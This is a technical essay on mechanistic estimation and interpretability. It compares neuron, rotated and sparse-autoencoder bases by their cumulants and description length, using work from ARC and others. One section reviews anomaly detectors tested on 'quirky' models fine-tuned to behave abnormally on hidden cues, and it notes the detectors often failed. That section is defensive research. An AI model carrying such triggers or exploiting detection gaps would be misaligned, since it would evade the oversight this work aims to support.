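The first factor is how much the directions overlap, the second is how often the latents fire together, and the third is how strongly they do so. Adding Iᵢⱼ over all ordered pairs gives the part of the reconstruction's average squared length that comes from interactions between latents. A pair of latents that never fire together therefore contributes nothing to this sum, even if their directions overlap heavily.

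In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, designs with tightly constrained encoders reduced the overlap between latents that fire together. Designs with less constrained encoders left more of the interactions in which two latents reinforce each other. Where these interactions remain, an estimator that ignored covariances would make errors that add up, as with the co-occurring words in Prieto and colleagues' networks.

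However, Iᵢⱼ isn't a covariance. It is zero for two latents that never fire together, although their covariance is negative. It also doesn't distinguish frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones, which is why Costa and Tolooshams report the three factors separately. If one pair fires together on 1% of tokens, with zᵢzⱼ = 1 each time, and another on 0.01% of tokens, with zᵢzⱼ = 100, then E[zᵢzⱼ] is 0.01 for both, but E[zᵢ²zⱼ²] is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. The covariance alone is therefore not enough for an estimator that needs fourth-order statistics.

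Larger groups of latents can also be dependent. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), concepts that form curved shapes in activation space imply groups of features that vary together continuously. Days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, are a simple case. Suppose an SAE has one on/off latent per day, and exactly one of the seven is on in any text that mentions a day. If all days are equally common in those texts, each pair of latents has a covariance of −1/49 there, and each triple has a third-order cumulant of 2/343.

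If an estimator tracks the covariances and sets the third-order cumulants to zero, it puts the probability that three given days are on together at

(1/7)³ − 3 × (1/7) × (1/49) = −2/343.

The true value is zero, and assuming independence would give 1/343. Tracking pairwise covariances makes this particular estimate worse than tracking no covariances. The covariances contain enough information to get the correct value, since three latents can't all be on if no two ever are, but the estimator has to use that fact instead of setting the untracked term to zero.

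Neither Li and colleagues nor Costa and Tolooshams measured third- or fourth-order cumulants of latents. Measuring them would require much more data. The 50,000 documents contain at most 51 million tokens, in which two independent latents of average frequency would coincide about 320 times. Three would coincide less than once, and there are about 730 billion triples. Researchers could use such a sample to find triples that fire together far more often than chance, but not to show that the remaining cumulants are negligible, so it is unknown whether SAE features turn high-order correlations into pairwise ones in a language model.

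### Correlation across a text

Attention layers in a language model combine information from different positions, so an estimate of the model's behaviour needs correlations between positions as well as within them. SAEs offer little help with correlations between positions, because they encode each token separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual SAE training loss amounts to assuming that latents at different positions are independent and follow the same distribution at every position.

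Real activations violate both assumptions. Lubana and colleagues found that combinations of the activations at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance at the current one. Some of this is automatic, since 500 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional model like Gemma-2-2B would account for about 22% of a random vector's squared length, but the remainder is still large. The activations also occupied more dimensions as the text went on, so a fixed L0 can't suit every position.

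With a dictionary of 16,384 latents, there are 268 million possible correlations between the latents at one position and those at another, and 134 billion between one position and 500 earlier ones. A text's topic and style presumably explain many of these correlations, as in the code example, but to make use of this an estimator has to represent the topic and style.

As a remedy, Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part that an attention mechanism can predict from the earlier text and a new part that a sparse code describes. On Gemma-2-2B, this method explained 73 to 79% of the variance, about as much as the best ordinary SAEs. The predictable part followed slow changes in the text more closely than ordinary latents did, scoring 0.75 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the latents. In stories, its changes lined up with the boundaries between events.

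This method handles correlations over time sensibly, because it models most of them explicitly and assumes independence only for what is new at each token. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may also be wrong. The method also replaces a simple sum of features with one whose strengths depend on a learned attention mechanism, so an estimator would have to calculate the effect of that mechanism too.

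### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even independent latents would describe only part of an activation. The ordinary SAEs in Lubana and colleagues' comparison explained 60 to 79% of the variance, depending on the design and the type of text. The other 21 to 40% is in the reconstruction error, and a table of latent correlations omits any correlations in that error.

The error is unlikely to be Gaussian noise. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, the SAEs missed most of the rare features, so the error must have contained them. A feature with strength 1 that is on with a small probability p adds about p to the variance, third cumulant and fourth cumulant along its direction. Treating the error as Gaussian keeps the contribution to the variance but discards the other two. Engels and colleagues studied the error in real models in 2024 and, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's summary, found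 that it may be "pathological and non-linear".

Costa and Tolooshams note that if the active latents have the best possible strengths for an input, the reconstruction error is perpendicular to all of their directions. The error could still depend on the latents, for example by being large whenever certain latents are on, and an estimator would then have to track cumulants that involve both the error and those latents. Describing the error neuron by neuron brings back the original problem, with 2.7 million covariances and about 2 billion third-order cumulants at the width of Gemma-2-2B.

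### Sparse features in random networks

The success of SAEs does not by itself show that networks are built from sparse, separate features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The SAEs had 64 latents per dimension, with 32 active on each token.

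A language model scored the latents by writing an explanation of each one from examples, then using it to identify which of the highlighted tokens had activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained one. The gap was wider in small models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model random noise in place of its word embeddings, and the scores fell almost to chance.

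SAE latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the average scores can't show whether SAEs learn anything from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

They suggest two reasons why random networks yield sparse latents. First, the sparsity may come from the text. If the input to a layer is a sum of sparse features, x = Dz, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has new directions but the same strengths z. Second, random ReLU layers may make their inputs look sparser, even when those inputs are Gaussian. Their small-scale experiments gave some support for both.

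Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions they had fixed at random or allowed to move only a little from a random start. Here are the main scores, where higher is better:

| | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
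| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An SAE can do well on the usual tests even when its directions are close to random. Sparsity is even weaker evidence, because the design often imposes it. For example, a TopK SAE with k = 32 activates exactly 32 latents on every input. If its latents were rare and independent, that number would vary between inputs with a standard deviation of almost 6. The fixed count therefore guarantees some negative correlation between latents, whatever the network is doing.

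For an estimator, it matters whether the cross-cumulants are small, not whether the features come from training or from the text. None of these scores measures the cross-cumulants. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs would make a good comparison when measuring them. If their latents turned out to be as independent as those of fully trained SAEs, learning the directions would have helped the estimator very little.

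## Once the dictionary is paid for, which basis gives the smaller explanation?

Even perfectly independent features can make an explanation longer, because the explanation has to include their directions. The neuron basis adds no length, since an estimator already has the network's weights, and those determine which coordinates are the neurons.

### Why coordinates are not free

If coordinates didn't count toward an explanation's length, someone could choose the network's output as the first coordinate and give its mean as the whole explanation. That explanation would be one number long and uninformative. A dictionary can contain the answer in a similar way. If each of a million recorded activations becomes a dictionary direction, a single active latent can reconstruct any of them perfectly. But the dictionary is then a copy of the data, and an estimate based on it is just a sampled average.

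Switching to principal components leaves the size of the explanation unchanged once the rotation is counted. For 100 neurons, the covariance matrix has 5,050 distinct numbers. Principal components replace these with 100 variances, but specifying the rotation takes another 4,950 angles, for a total of 5,050.

Surprise accounting counts every free parameter of an explanation towards its total surprise, including the directions of a learned basis. A learned basis is therefore worth having when it removes more surprise than its directions add. The Alignment Research Center applies the same standard to a lookup table of memorised facts, which is a good enough explanation if no other has a lower total surprise.

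There is no settled rule for how many bits a dictionary should add to the length of an explanation. The center compares its total to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for statistical models, which adds ½log₂N bits for each parameter fitted to N observations. With a million activations, that is about 10 bits per parameter. A dictionary of 100,000 numbers then adds about a million bits, so it has to save one bit per activation to make up for its own length. With a billion activations, it has to save only 0.0015 bits per activation. The center's example circuit had exactly 256 inputs, but a network that accepts any list of real numbers has no natural choice of N.

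A dictionary can also have a much shorter description than the list of its entries. For the network that adds modulo 59, specifying four of the 29 possible frequencies takes less than 15 bits. Directions fixed at random can be described by just the seed of the random-number generator. Even a trained SAE is the output of a short program, given the network, the training text and a seed. But that program has to run the network on a huge number of inputs, which a mechanistic estimate is supposed to avoid. A trained dictionary therefore adds little to the explanation if we measure size by program length, but a lot if we measure it by computation. Counting stored numbers is a crude compromise, but it makes the comparison easy.

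### Counting numbers for 100 neurons

Take a layer of 100 neurons whose activations are sums of 1,000 independent features. The dictionary has 1,000 directions with 100 entries each, or 100,000 numbers. Each order then takes only 1,000 more, one cumulant per feature, because the formula for sums of independent features supplies the rest. In the neuron basis, there are 5,050 distinct cumulants at order 2, 171,700 at order 3 and 4,421,275 at order 4. The totals, leaving out the means, are:

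| Orders tracked | Neurons | Features, with dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,050 | 101,000 |
| 2 and 3 | 176,750 | 102,000 |
| 2 to 4 | 4,598,025 | 103,000 |

If only covariances matter, the features take 20 times as many numbers as the neurons. Once third-order cumulants matter, the features take 42% fewer numbers than the neurons, and at order 4 the neurons take about 45 times as many as the features.

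At order 2, widening the layer doesn't make the features a smaller explanation, because a dictionary with more than half as many directions as neurons always takes more numbers than the covariance matrix. At order 3, with ten features per neuron, the features take fewer numbers than the neurons in any layer of 57 or more neurons. At the width of Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary of 16,384 latents is about 14 times as large as the covariance matrix, but the neurons' third-order table is about 54 times as large as the dictionary.

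The break-even point is the same if we count multiplications. Calculating the variance of one neuron in the next layer takes about 10,000 multiplications from the covariance matrix of the 100 neurons. It takes about 100,000 from the features, mostly to calculate the neuron's weight on each feature. The neuron's third cumulant takes about a million multiplications from the full neuron table, but still about 100,000 from the features.

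This comparison puts the neuron basis at a disadvantage because it assumes that the neurons' tables are stored entry by entry. An estimator can compress those tables into a small set of shared directions, as 504aldo did in the White-Box Estimation Challenge, and still apply the activation function neuron by neuron. When features are independent, a dictionary compresses the tables in this way at every order. Much of the reduction in size may therefore be possible without learned features.

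### Correlated features and repeated use

Correlations between features reduce the saving, which is 74,750 numbers at orders 2 and 3 together. Each correlated pair with graded strengths needs three more numbers, one for the covariance and two for third-order cumulants. About 25,000 such pairs eliminate the saving. That is 5% of all pairs, or about 50 correlated partners per feature. Having to list which pairs are correlated would lower the limit further. If all 499,500 pairs are correlated, the features need about 1.6 million numbers, nine times as many as the neurons need.

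At order 4, the features' total can include every pairwise cumulant up to that order and still be smaller than the neurons', at 3.1 million against 4.6 million. Tracking dependence within every triple of features would take far more, since there are 166 million triples. A compact description of the correlations would help at any order. With 25 numbers per feature, as in SynthSAEBench, it would take only 25,000 numbers here.

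Reusing the dictionary for several kinds of input, such as code, dialogue and scientific papers, moves the break-even point back in favor of the features. Their directions can stay the same while their strengths change, so each new kind of input takes 5,050 covariances in the neuron basis but only 1,000 variances in the feature basis. With 25 kinds of input, the feature basis takes fewer numbers in total, even if only covariances matter. If each kind also requires 3,000 covariances between features, the break-even point rises to 96 kinds.

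By contrast, a single question about one known concept might need only one direction of 100 numbers. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review evidence consistent with this from 113 classification tasks, where classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. They argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody specified in advance. A dictionary is likewise easier to justify when there are many questions or when the questions are still unknown.

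### Sparse autoencoders as compression

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, measured SAEs in bits. They imagine sending a layer's activations to a friend. The friend receives the decoder once, and then the latents for each token. If L₀ of the D latents are active and each strength takes B bits, one token takes at most about

L₀(B + log₂D) bits,

where log₂D bits identify an active latent. An SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 has 25,000 latents with 65 active, and each strength takes 7 bits, so the total is 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw coordinates at 7 bits each takes 5,376.

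They also consider the extreme dictionary with one direction for every possible text of 128 tokens, and calculate that it needs 13,993 bits. That figure comes from multiplying by 7 where their formula adds it. The formula gives 7 + 128 × log₂50,257, or about 2,006 bits. The extreme dictionary is still worse than the SAE, but by much less.

The comparison with raw coordinates is also closer than it looks, because the SAE loses information and, as Ayonrinde and colleagues point out, explains 93% of the variance. For independent Gaussian coordinates, an ideal code with the same 7% error would need only ½log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1.9 bits per coordinate, or about 1,470 bits in all. Correlations between coordinates would shorten that code further. Leaving out the order of the active latents would also shorten the SAE code, by about 300 bits. After such improvements either code might be the shorter one, but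 the SAE code is unlikely to be four times shorter.

The decoder has 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. With the saving per token that Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate, the SAE saves that many bits after about 39,000 tokens. With a saving of 300 bits per token, it would take about 500,000 tokens, which is still a small amount of text for a language model. The dictionary therefore adds almost nothing to the total length when the goal is to compress a large dataset. An estimator that produces one average has no such dataset over which to spread the dictionary's bits.

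Compressing activations is also a different task from explaining a network. A token of text takes at most 15.6 bits to send, and anyone with GPT-2 could recompute every activation from the text. An estimator already has the network but lacks a short description of how the activations vary together.

Description length is still informative about that, because Ayonrinde and colleagues want each feature to be understandable on its own. Their code therefore sends each latent separately, and the total length is the sum of the latents' entropies. If the latents depend on one another, this code wastes exactly as many bits as tracking all the dependence would save.

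Their example of feature splitting shows the effect. Suppose an activation contains two on/off features, A and B, each on 10% of the time. An SAE can learn two latents, or it can learn three that are never on together: A alone, B alone, and both. The three-latent version always has fewer active latents on average, so it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. If A and B are independent, however, three latents take 0.954 bits per input and two take 0.938. Three latents give the shorter code only when the correlation exceeds about 0.16. If A and B are on together 5% of the time, three latents take 0.859 bits and two take 0.938. But keeping two latents and tracking their covariance would take 0.848 bits and require storing one extra number, whereas a third latent requires storing a whole new direction.

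Hierarchies give a similar result. In the earlier example of dogs and golden retrievers, the sparsity penalty favoured separate latents for retrievers and other dogs. Coding those two latents separately takes 1.94 bits per input. Coding "dog" and "retriever" latents separately takes 1.69 bits, or 1.52 if the retriever latent is sent only when the dog latent is on. Ayonrinde and colleagues use such examples to show that the sparsest dictionary can be a poor choice for an estimator that assumes independence, though the examples prove nothing about real networks.

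They also tested the idea on handwritten digits by training SAEs of different widths to the same reconstruction error. An intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes. Narrower SAEs learned small fragments that could belong to many digits, and wider ones learned something close to whole digits. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which cites this work, examines the related question of which readouts sparse compression preserves.

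### How many neurons does a circuit need?

Researchers have argued about the size of explanations mostly in terms of circuits. A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. To test a circuit, researchers replace every unit outside it with that unit's average value and measure the fraction of the behaviour that remains, called the circuit's faithfulness. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than a model with every unit replaced.

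In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared features with neurons on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked the units using integrated gradients, a method that moves a unit's value in small steps between its values on singular and plural versions of the sentence and averages its effect on the output along the way. Fewer than 100 features explained most of the behaviour, but it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

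These feature circuits include the SAEs' reconstruction errors as extra units, and a single error unit can carry a lot of information. When Marks and colleagues removed the error units for the residual stream, performance collapsed. The circuit they examined in detail, for agreement across a relative clause, had 86 units and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with two changes. The first was in which values they counted as neurons. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate axis of the residual stream or of a block's output, including places where no activation function acts. Arora and colleagues instead used the values inside each feed-forward block, just after the activation function. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller than those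 built from the blocks' outputs.

The second change was to rank units with RelP, which replaces the model's non-linear steps with linear approximations that are exact for the given input. RelP needs one backward pass, while the paper's version of integrated gradients needs ten. With both changes, neurons and SAE features gave circuits of similar size.

| | Pythia-70M (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B (2026) |
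|---|---|---|
| What counts as a neuron | Axes of the stream and of block outputs | Values after the activation function |
| Ranking method | Integrated gradients | RelP |
| Neurons needed | About 1,500 for half the effect | About 200 for nearly all of it |

The two results are compatible. Rotating the residual stream leaves a transformer's outputs unchanged, so there was little reason to expect the stream's axes to give small circuits. But the neurons in a feed-forward block already form a dictionary with more directions than dimensions, and this dictionary requires nothing beyond the model's weights. Each of Llama's blocks has 14,336 neurons, and each neuron writes its own direction into a stream with 4,096 dimensions.

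With equally large circuits, the neurons give a much smaller explanation. Naming one of Llama's 458,752 feed-forward neurons takes about 19 bits, so a list of 200 takes fewer than 4,000 bits. The SAEs that Arora and colleagues used have eight latents per dimension, so a single layer's dictionary contains 134 million numbers. They found similar results on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where widening the SAEs made little difference to circuit size.

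### Neurons inside learned dictionaries

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026), a reply, suggests a reason for the tie. It studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. Many of the learned features were copies of single neurons, reading and writing nearly the same directions. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but 58% to 83% of all feature activity.

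The better basis depends on the test. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each block and corrected the result with one trained linear map. This changed Gemma 3 4B's predictions less than substituting a transcoder did. The transcoder reconstructed the block's output more accurately, though, so part of what it learned seems to matter little for the model's predictions. The linear map has about 6.6 million numbers, while a transcoder with 262,144 features has about 1.3 billion.

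Training the same transcoder from two random starts gave different dictionaries. Of a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in the second run, and about half of those were copies of neurons. The block has 20,480 neurons, counting each one's positive and negative values separately, so an explanation could describe a copied neuron with a 14-bit pointer instead of a full direction. For the features that change from run to run, it has to include many numbers that depend on the random start.

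Learned features matched specific concepts better than neurons did. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at the text that most strongly activated the best-matching unit. That text contained the phrase in 76% of cases when the unit was a transcoder feature, but almost never when it was a neuron. They are unsure whether the original model represents those phrases separately, and their main results cover only dense models and single-layer transcoders.

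Other work from 2026 is divided. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used a language model to sort the units of Gemma-2-2B's circuits into named concepts, for 100 questions such as "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is". The language model could place 60% of the transcoder features but only 22% of the neurons. The neuron circuits averaged 148 units, close to the cap of 150, while the feature circuits averaged 45. In one example, the feature circuit had a group for the intermediate step "Vermont" that the neuron circuit lacked.

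By contrast, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit of just 18 neurons in Pythia-1b. All 18 ranked in the top 35 under both RelP and integrated gradients, so the choice of ranking method made little difference there. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still prefers SAE features because they make circuits easier to read, but reports that with large dictionaries, intervention-based methods need too much computation to be practical.

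All of these studies count influential units, not tracked correlations. Two units are both influential whether a network outputs x₁ + x₂ or x₁x₂, but the average output depends on their covariance only when the network outputs the product.

A small circuit limits how many correlations could matter. Replacing a unit with its average removes all its correlations, so if the behaviour survives, those correlations were not essential to it. A set of 200 neurons has 20,100 distinct second-order cumulants and about 1.35 million third-order ones, while a set of 100 features has 5,050 and 171,700. But this limit applies only to the task tested. The agreement tests use sentences built from four templates, and the score is an average, so a correlation that matters only on rare inputs could easily go unnoticed.

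### Detecting unusual activations

Anomaly detection provides a closer comparison, because some detectors score an input using the same statistics that an estimator would track. The Mahalanobis distance d of an activation x uses the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of normal activations:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

If normal activations are Gaussian, the surprise of an activation x increases linearly with d², its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean. For two neurons with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the activation (2, 2) has d² ≈ 4.2, while (2, −2) has d² = 80. A detector that ignored the covariance would score both as 8.

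The distance uses the full covariance matrix, so no invertible linear change of coordinates affects it. Rotating or whitening the activations therefore can't improve a detector based on it, but an SAE's non-linear encoder might.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has tested such detectors on "quirky" language models, which researchers fine-tune to behave abnormally when the input contains certain cues. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) also tests the Mahalanobis distance on quirky models, and points out that anomaly detection makes no assumption about how the abnormal behaviour arises. In EleutherAI's *mad research update*, detectors based on activations were more accurate on versions of Mistral 7B than detectors based on estimates of each unit's effect on the output. Combining the two kinds of information helped little.

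EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* added a detector that used SAE latents from Llama 3.1, which performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. If the latents had made normal behaviour much simpler to describe, we might have expected the detector to do better. This evidence is weak, however, because detection was difficult in every basis and because detecting a quirk is a different problem from estimating an average. EleutherAI called the overall results discouraging, since a model could be clearly quirky without any of its methods detecting this reliably.

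No published experiment appears to run one heuristic estimator on the neurons, rotated coordinates and learned features of the same trained network and compare the errors for explanations of equal size. A fair comparison would have to allow explanations in the other bases as many extra numbers as the dictionary contains. At the width of Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary of 16,384 latents contains as many numbers as the whole covariance matrix plus about 35 million third-order cumulants (1.7% of the third-order table).

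## Can one basis serve every layer, every input and all of training?

Most of the comparisons so far cover one layer at a time. But an estimator can describe each layer quite well and still get the output badly wrong, because some facts are simple only when we consider two layers together.

### The same calculation done twice

In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center gives an example of this. Let h be a function that returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, in a pattern too complicated to summarise. The first layer of a network turns its input x into the pair (x, h(x)). The second layer receives the pair as (x, y), computes h(x) again, and outputs 1 if the result equals y, so the output is always 1.

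A layer-by-layer estimator fits a distribution to the pair (x, y) and passes only that fit to the next layer. If the fit is too simple to capture h, it treats y as a coin flip independent of x. The second layer then appears to compare two independent coin flips, so the estimate is 0.5.

With a simpler h we can see which correlation went missing. Let x consist of 20 independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and let h be their product. Any 20 of the 21 numbers x₁, …, x₂₀, y are independent, so all the cross-cumulants in the first layer's output are zero up to order 20. The first non-zero one is

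κ(x₁, x₂, …, x₂₀, y) = 1,

which has order 21. An estimator that kept every cumulant up to order 20 would still answer 0.5, and no invertible linear change of coordinates would help, because such changes never mix orders.

Now keep the intermediate steps of both layers. The first layer starts with p₁ = x₁ and multiplies in one flip at a time, pₖ = pₖ₋₁xₖ, until it reaches y = p₂₀. The second layer does the same with q₁ = x₁ and qₖ = qₖ₋₁xₖ. Each flip is independent of the earlier ones, so

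Cov(pₖ, qₖ) = Cov(pₖ₋₁, qₖ₋₁) Var(xₖ) = 1.

The output is (1 + y·q₂₀)/2, and its average is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The calculation takes 19 covariances between matching steps. Done gate by gate, it also uses 19 third-order cumulants, κ(pₖ, qₖ₋₁, xₖ). These correlations of orders 2 and 3 across two layers replace a correlation of order 21 within one layer.

The list is short only if the estimator can identify which steps match. Of the 361 pairs of steps here, only 19 have a nonzero covariance. For the scrambled function, ARC hopes an estimator could detect that the two layers perform similar computations and treat h(x) as a single coin flip that the network uses twice.

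### What a joint model can represent

ARC concludes that one has to model the activations of all the layers at once. This raises the new problem of keeping the activations of different layers consistent with each other, since the input and the weights determine the activations of every later layer.

Suppose a joint model gives some probability to combinations of activations that no input can produce. A network could contain a check that its own activations are consistent. The check would always pass, but the model would give failure some probability, and the network's response to a failure would distort the estimate.

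If the model instead allows only combinations that some input produces, it is equivalent to a distribution over inputs, and its estimate is exactly right for that distribution. But this restriction rules out some sensible estimates. ARC's example is a function with N possible inputs that is equally likely to return 0 everywhere or to return 1 on exactly one input. If it is computationally hard to tell which, the sensible estimate of the function's average is 1/(2N). A model restricted to real inputs can only give a non-zero estimate if it includes an input where the function returns 1, and it is hard to find out whether such an input exists. So in practice its estimate has to be 0.

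ARC's tentative solution is to keep summary statistics, such as moments, without requiring that any distribution has them. The statistics might be inconsistent, as long as nobody knows of a particular inconsistency. Cumulant propagation also drops this requirement when it truncates its tables, and doing so may therefore be necessary for guesses like 1/(2N). Its negative averages for squares are still unjustified, though, because it is well known that an average of squares can't be negative.

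### Dictionaries that span layers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are normally trained on one layer each. If a feature persists through ten layers, ten SAEs may each learn a latent for it, and those latents will be almost perfectly correlated. With 2,048 latents per layer, the ten layers have about 210 million pairs of latents to consider.

A crosscoder replaces these with one set of latents for all the layers. Its encoder reads the activations x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴸ⁾ together, and its decoder has a separate set of directions for each layer l:

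f = ReLU(W⁽¹⁾x⁽¹⁾ + … + W⁽ᴸ⁾x⁽ᴸ⁾ + c),  x̂⁽ˡ⁾ = D⁽ˡ⁾f + d⁽ˡ⁾.

If the latents are independent and the reconstruction is accurate, the formula for sums of independent features applies to all the layers at once. The covariance between neuron p in layer 3 and neuron r in layer 8, for instance, is

Σ (over features j) Var(fⱼ) D⁽³⁾ₚⱼ D⁽⁸⁾ᵣⱼ.

A crosscoder with 2,048 latents for ten layers of 256 neurons has about 5.2 million numbers in its directions, the same number as ten separate SAEs. But it needs only 2,048 variances, and it has no copies of a feature whose correlations must be tracked. In the coin-flip network, a single latent could stand for both y and q₂₀.

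However, a crosscoder learns all this from recorded activations. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center describes mechanistic estimation through a series of prohibitions, including one against concluding that a neuron in layer 6 is correlated with a neuron in layer 8 because they were correlated on 100 samples. By that standard, we can use a crosscoder to choose where to look for dependences between layers, but the estimator must still compute their sizes from the weights.

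A crosscoder also doesn't explain how one layer produces the next, since its latents may depend on later layers as well as earlier ones. Transcoders are better suited to that, because their latents depend only on the input to a feed-forward block. If the input is a sum of features fᵢ with directions dᵢ, then before its ReLU, latent j equals

Σ (over features i) (wⱼ·dᵢ)fᵢ + cⱼ,

where wⱼ holds the latent's reading weights. The numbers wⱼ·dᵢ say how strongly each feature in one layer drives each feature in the next, which is what an estimator needs to move forward. But the estimate then describes a network in which the transcoder has replaced the original block. Rare behaviour that depends on the transcoder's errors would be missing.

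### Keeping what later steps will use

The rest of the computation can also affect whether a direction is worth keeping. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* makes this precise for a product of many random factors, each a function of the same input x. The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the running product g(x) after each step. If f(x) is the product of the remaining factors, the final answer is the average of f(x)g(x), so the simplified version of g only has to give nearly the same average when multiplied by f.

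Suppose g has a component of size 1 along one direction and of size 10 along another. These directions are functions of x, but they behave like the axes of an ordinary space. The components of f along them are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 respectively. Dropping the smaller component of g causes an expected squared error of 1² × 2² = 4, while dropping the larger one causes an error of 10² × 0.1² = 1. If there is room for only one component, the estimator should keep the smaller one.

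The method averages f fᵀ over the possible remaining factors, finds the eigenvectors of that average, and keeps those with the largest eigenvalues. The Local Interaction Basis followed a similar principle when it scaled directions by their effect on the next layer, but this method accounts for all the remaining factors.

The best basis can change at every step, but it doesn't have to. One of ARC's problems is to find the probability that a random point lies on the right side of many random planes through the origin. No direction is special, so polynomials sorted by degree are suitable coordinates at every step. ARC has mostly succeeded on problems with this much symmetry. A trained network's later layers respond to particular directions, and there is no similar reason to expect one basis to suit all of those layers.

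### Simple distributions within clusters

Conditioning on one well-chosen fact can help more than any change of axes. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates this with logical formulas. Suppose there are 20 variables, each true or false with equal probability, and 20 conditions, each of which requires at least one of three randomly chosen variables to be true. The problem is to find the probability that all the conditions hold.

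Each condition holds with probability 7/8, so if they were independent, the probability that all 20 hold would be (7/8)²⁰, or 6.9%. But all the conditions are easier to meet when many variables are true. The Alignment Research Center suggests assuming independence only after fixing the number of true variables, then averaging over that number, so that one extra variable replaces many weak correlations. This gives 19.0%, which is exactly right on average for conditions chosen in this way.

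The same can work for activations. Suppose half the inputs are code and half are prose. Two neurons have mean 0 and variance 1 on both, but their correlation is +0.8 on code and −0.8 on prose. Their overall covariance is zero, while κ(x₁, x₁, x₂, x₂) is 1.28, and no rotation removes all the fourth-order cross-cumulants. If the two neurons are jointly Gaussian within each kind of text, the average of ReLU(x₁)ReLU(x₂) is 0.414 on code and 0.014 on prose, or 0.214 overall. A single Gaussian fitted to all inputs gives 0.159, about a quarter too low. Two Gaussians, one for each kind of text, give the exact average using only means and covariances.

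In a mixture like this, all the higher-order cumulants come from differences between the clusters. If c is the cluster, and each cluster is Gaussian, the third-order cumulants are

κ(x, y, z) = Cov(E[x|c], Cov(y,z|c)) + Cov(E[y|c], Cov(x,z|c)) + Cov(E[z|c], Cov(x,y|c)) + κ(E[x|c], E[y|c], E[z|c]).

A third-order correlation between neurons could arise just because one neuron's average and the covariance of two others both change with the input's topic.

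Two Gaussian clusters can always share a basis if both have nonzero variance in every direction. Whitening the first cluster turns its covariance matrix into the identity, which further rotation leaves unchanged. We can then choose a rotation that makes the second cluster's covariance matrix diagonal, so the coordinates are independent within both clusters. A third cluster's covariance matrix usually won't be diagonal in this basis, and there is no freedom left to make it so. In general, then, each cluster needs its own local directions.

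### Clusters or one large dictionary?

At width 256, a mean and a full covariance matrix take 33,152 numbers per cluster, so 15 clusters take slightly fewer numbers than a dictionary of 2,048 features, which takes 524,288. If activations within a cluster vary mainly along ten directions, with equal noise in all the others, each cluster takes only 2,817 numbers, and 186 clusters would fit in the same space as the dictionary.

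Clusters are a poor way to describe attributes that combine freely. If a text can be formal or informal, in English or in French, and about law or about sport, a mixture needs eight clusters to cover the combinations. With 20 such attributes it needs over a million, whereas a dictionary could represent each attribute with one direction. But a dictionary of independent features can't represent a correlation that changes sign between code and prose, unless it includes something equivalent to a cluster. A combination may work best, with a few clusters for broad differences and shared features within them.

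There is some evidence for the clusters. Fischer and colleagues' success with means and covariances relied on giving each class of handwritten digit its own Gaussian. Li and colleagues found code and English groups in Gemma-2-2B, but this is weaker evidence because they grouped latents rather than inputs and did not test whether activations look Gaussian within each topic.

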